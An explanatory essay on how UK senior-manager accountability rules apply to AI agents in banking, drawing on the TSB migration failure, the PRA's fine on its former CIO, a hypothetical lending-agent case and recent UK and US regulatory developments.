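TSB moved off the Lloyds systems over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. The failures affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to fully resolve them. Returning to the Lloyds systems was practically impossible.

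In December 2022, the PRA and the FCA fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. In April 2023, the PRA fined Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. The fine was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, less 30% because he settled. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* describes this as the first enforcement action for a breach of the conduct rules specific to senior managers. The PRA did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless. The case is a useful guide but a fairly weak precedent, because he settled and no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable.

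### What Abarca should have asked the supplier

The PRA penalised Abarca for relying too much on SABIS's assurances, not for failing to find for himself the configuration, capacity and coding faults that caused most of the technical problems. SABIS's letter and the subcontractors' statements consisted partly of "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation", and nearly all of them mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

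The PRA thought Abarca should have asked SABIS what it and the critical subcontractors had completed. He could have requested an updated letter before the board's decision on 18 April, and further formal assurances from the subcontractors. He should also have checked whether SABIS had critically assessed what they told it, and whether it had good control over their testing. The subcontractors' contracts met the PRA's requirements, but that wasn't evidence that the subcontractors had done the work.

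The PRA also criticised Abarca for not ensuring that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the early services went wrong. TSB's board had been warned in October 2017 that the bank still could not understand the risks of SABIS's services, including those from subcontractors.

Abarca had helped to run SABIS, which belonged to the same group as TSB, so he probably knew it better than most customers know their suppliers. The PRA found that TSB had relied on SABIS too much because of that shared ownership. A bank that has used the same AI supplier for years could also come to rely on it too much.

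### Raising an AI agent's lending limit

Suppose an executive named Helen Marsh runs small-business lending at a bank. An AI agent from an outside supplier can raise credit lines by up to £5,000 without approval. Staff have reviewed 3,000 of its decisions and found no serious errors, so Marsh wants to raise the limit to £25,000. The supplier writes that the agent's next version "will be ready" for larger loans, and Marsh approves the change.

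The agent then grants 3,000 larger increases. In 60 of them, it counts a parent company's cash as the borrower's, a mistake that never mattered with small loans. If the regulator finds that the bank's controls broke its rules, it will ask what Marsh did to prevent the breach. The PRA's criticisms of Abarca suggest which records would help her.

| What went wrong at TSB | Question for Marsh to ask | Record that would help show reasonable steps |
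|---|---|---|
| SABIS described what it expected to finish | What has the supplier already tested? | Dated results for this version, with a list of unfinished tests |
| Abarca did not request an updated letter | Has anything changed since the tests? | A new confirmation, with the version number, just before approval |
| TSB did not formally reassess SABIS after early faults | What went wrong under the £5,000 limit? | A log of errors and near misses, and a fresh assessment of the supplier |
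| Abarca did not check how SABIS had assessed its subcontractors | Whose model and data does the supplier use, and how does it check them? | A list of those companies and evidence of the supplier's checks |
| The board did not see SABIS's letter | What should the approving committee see? | Minutes, with the original test results and any objections |

The most important record is of tests on larger loans. The 3,000 small increases would help Marsh very little. The agent's mistake affects one larger application in 50, so a test of 30 such applications would have had a 55% chance of missing it, while a test of 300 would have had less than a 1% chance. If Marsh had tested 300 and the agent later failed in some much rarer way, she would have a good defence.

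Unlike Abarca, Marsh can lower the limit again. Her records should therefore also include a cap on the number of larger increases before the first review, the conditions for returning to £5,000, and what staff did when an alert went off. If the review could detect the mistake, a cap of 300 would have limited the agent to about six of these bad loans.

TSB's outside consultants produced over 40 reports on the migration, but the board still lacked the letter it most needed. A note showing that Marsh rejected the supplier's first set of tests, and why, would be better evidence than hundreds of pages that nobody questioned.

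### Whether a manager can answer for an opaque system

Many people find it unfair to penalise a manager for decisions that nobody can understand. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a manager who approves an AI tool after good test results. Specialists have warned that the tool may behave unexpectedly, and the bank has added imperfect safeguards. Average decision time falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases customers get the same result as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally to blame, but thinks the question is open under the current rules.

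Health & Protection quotes Sheldon Mills, who led the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, as saying that the framework was designed for "decisions made by people, approved by people". The Mills Review finds that accountability becomes harder to trace as models change and firms depend more on outside suppliers.

The opposing view is that the manager answers for choosing the system, limiting it and monitoring its results, all of which a person can understand. The head of a lending department already answers for the decisions of dozens of loan officers without knowing exactly why each one approved a loan. Similarly, Marsh can explain why she allowed a language model to lend £25,000 without being able to explain how it weighs a set of accounts.

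This view seems stronger, and Addleshaw Goddard's example helps show why. Suppose the tool handles 200 cases a week and fails badly in 5% of them. If staff check 100 results a week and can recognise a failure, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one in the first week. A manager who suspends the tool after a month will have let it harm about 40 customers, while one who never checks will have let it harm about 500 in a year. Only the first manager has taken reasonable steps, though neither understands the model's inner workings better than the other.

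The argument is weaker when failures are very rare or take years to appear. No affordable test is likely to find a fault that affects one loan in 20,000. A manager who capped the possible loss and acted quickly should not be penalised in such cases, and the existing "reasonable steps" standard allows for that. The manager should also record why the bank didn't choose a clearer system.

Managers can still fairly complain about uncertainty. Like American banks under the OCC's framework, Marsh can't know how many test cases would satisfy a regulator, and the people who judge her decision will already know what went wrong. If she expects them to be harsh, she may keep a slow manual process that serves customers worse. Addleshaw Goddard notes that Parliament appears to have heard evidence that worries about personal liability were holding back some uses of AI.

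### From the Treasury Committee to the FCA's guidance

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, concluded that the FCA and the PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The committee had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of tools whose workings they could not see. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers should obtain to be considered to have done their job. It also recommended AI-specific stress tests.

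Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Bank of England rejected the committee's description of its approach as "wait and see". The FCA pointed to its existing rules and to a 2024 explanation of how they apply to AI.

In May, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). This makes sense where reviewers approve almost everything they see. A senior manager who must answer for the results has a reason to find out whether those reviewers catch any errors, and to replace them with a better control if they don't. But accountability works mostly after the event. It won't stop an AI agent from wrongly cutting off a bakery's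 credit, so decisions that are hard to undo may still need someone's approval beforehand.

The Mills Review, which followed in July, found the regime sound. It reported that no firm had argued for changing the regime's model of accountability, although many were considering how to keep complying as they automated more. The review argued for personal accountability partly because companies racing to adopt AI may treat fines as a cost of growth, a point that A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* highlights. Shareholders bear a fine on the bank, but a manager's own penalty is harder to dismiss as a business expense. The review also recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps when AI acts with more autonomy.

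The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from the regulator's supervision, its work with industry and the AI tests it runs with firms. These are meant to help firms apply the existing rules (LawFuel, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI*, 2026). The guidance also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). Abarca had likewise relied too heavily on SABIS.

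David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the guidance shed little light on what the regulator expects. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that later in November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. The reminder makes clear who is responsible, but Marsh also needs to know how much evidence is enough. The FCA could help by publishing a few worked cases that show the number of tests, the limits and the monitoring it would have accepted in each.

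### Responsibility shared with suppliers

An AI developer's executives are generally outside the regime, even if their model causes the loss. The bank's manager can't hand responsibility to them, since the PRA's notice on Abarca states that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". The rule stops a bank from blaming its supplier for everything, but it also puts the duty on a manager who may be unable to get the necessary information.

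A small lender has much less influence over a large AI company than Abarca had over SABIS, and Addleshaw Goddard thinks detailed checks may not be realistic for some proprietary tools. In that case the supplier's secrecy would be a poor reason for a high limit, so a reasonable manager could test the model from the outside and keep its limit low, or buy a different one.

The Treasury can also designate an important supplier as a critical third party, which brings the services it provides to financial firms under the regulators' oversight. The Treasury Committee wanted major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026, and in April the Treasury said it expected to make its first decisions that year. Designation could give regulators information that a single bank can't obtain, but it would not determine how a bank and its supplier share the cost of a particular bad loan.

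Responsibility is even harder to assign when customers use their own AI agents. If the bakery's agent accepts a loan that the owner didn't want, the fault could lie with the owner's instructions, the agent's developer or the bank. The Mills Review expects firms that can't settle liability in advance to ask the customer to confirm each step. That would protect both sides but remove much of the convenience of having an agent.

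### Late penalties and redress for customers

Abarca's penalty came five years after the migration, and more than three years after he stopped being a senior manager at TSB. If a supplier updates an AI agent every three months, it will go through about 20 versions in five years. The bank therefore has to keep the test results, instructions and decision records for old versions, or neither the regulator nor the manager will be able to show what happened. Marsh should make sure the bank will keep them if she leaves.

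The delay also weakens the deterrent. Abarca paid about a tenth of one year's income, and a manager who expects to change jobs in two years may care more about this year's lending target. The damage to a manager's reputation could matter more than the fine, but it comes just as late. Supervisors can act sooner by asking to see the records before a manager raises an agent's limit.

Fines also don't compensate customers. TSB separately paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. That would average about £17 for each of 1.9 million customers, although some lost far more than others.

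A manager may take every reasonable step and still oversee an agent that harms people. Suppose Marsh's agent wrongly cuts the credit lines of 80 firms because of a fault that no sensible test would have found. She should not pay a penalty, but the firms still need their credit restored and their losses covered. If redress depended on proving her at fault, they might wait years or get nothing. The bank should pay first and then try to recover the money from its supplier. It can absorb the loss better than a borrower such as a bakery can, and having to pay gives it a reason to prevent further losses.

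In a survey for the Mills Review, 67% of respondents worried about a lack of protection if AI in financial services went wrong, and such protection was what they most often said would encourage them to use it. That protection shouldn't depend on customers contesting automated decisions, since many never use their right to do so.

### Individual accountability in the United States

The United States has no equivalent regime. American banks don't have to give regulators a statement that assigns each part of the business to a named executive with a legal duty to take reasonable steps. American regulators can still fine or ban individual bankers, and their penalties are sometimes much harsher than the PRA's penalty against Abarca. In 2020, John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty after the bank's staff opened millions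 of accounts without customers' permission.

The OCC's new framework lets examiners consider who is accountable for an AI system, but it doesn't require banks to assign that accountability. American regulators may therefore have to work out who was in charge after a failure, and executives can blame one another. A British statement of responsibilities prevents some of that dispute, though it can't settle whether the executive acted reasonably. After Knight Capital's trading loss, the SEC penalised the firm but no individual executive. A similar statement would at least have identified the senior person responsible for the router, and the SEC could have asked that person why the firm didn't require anyone to check the technician's work.
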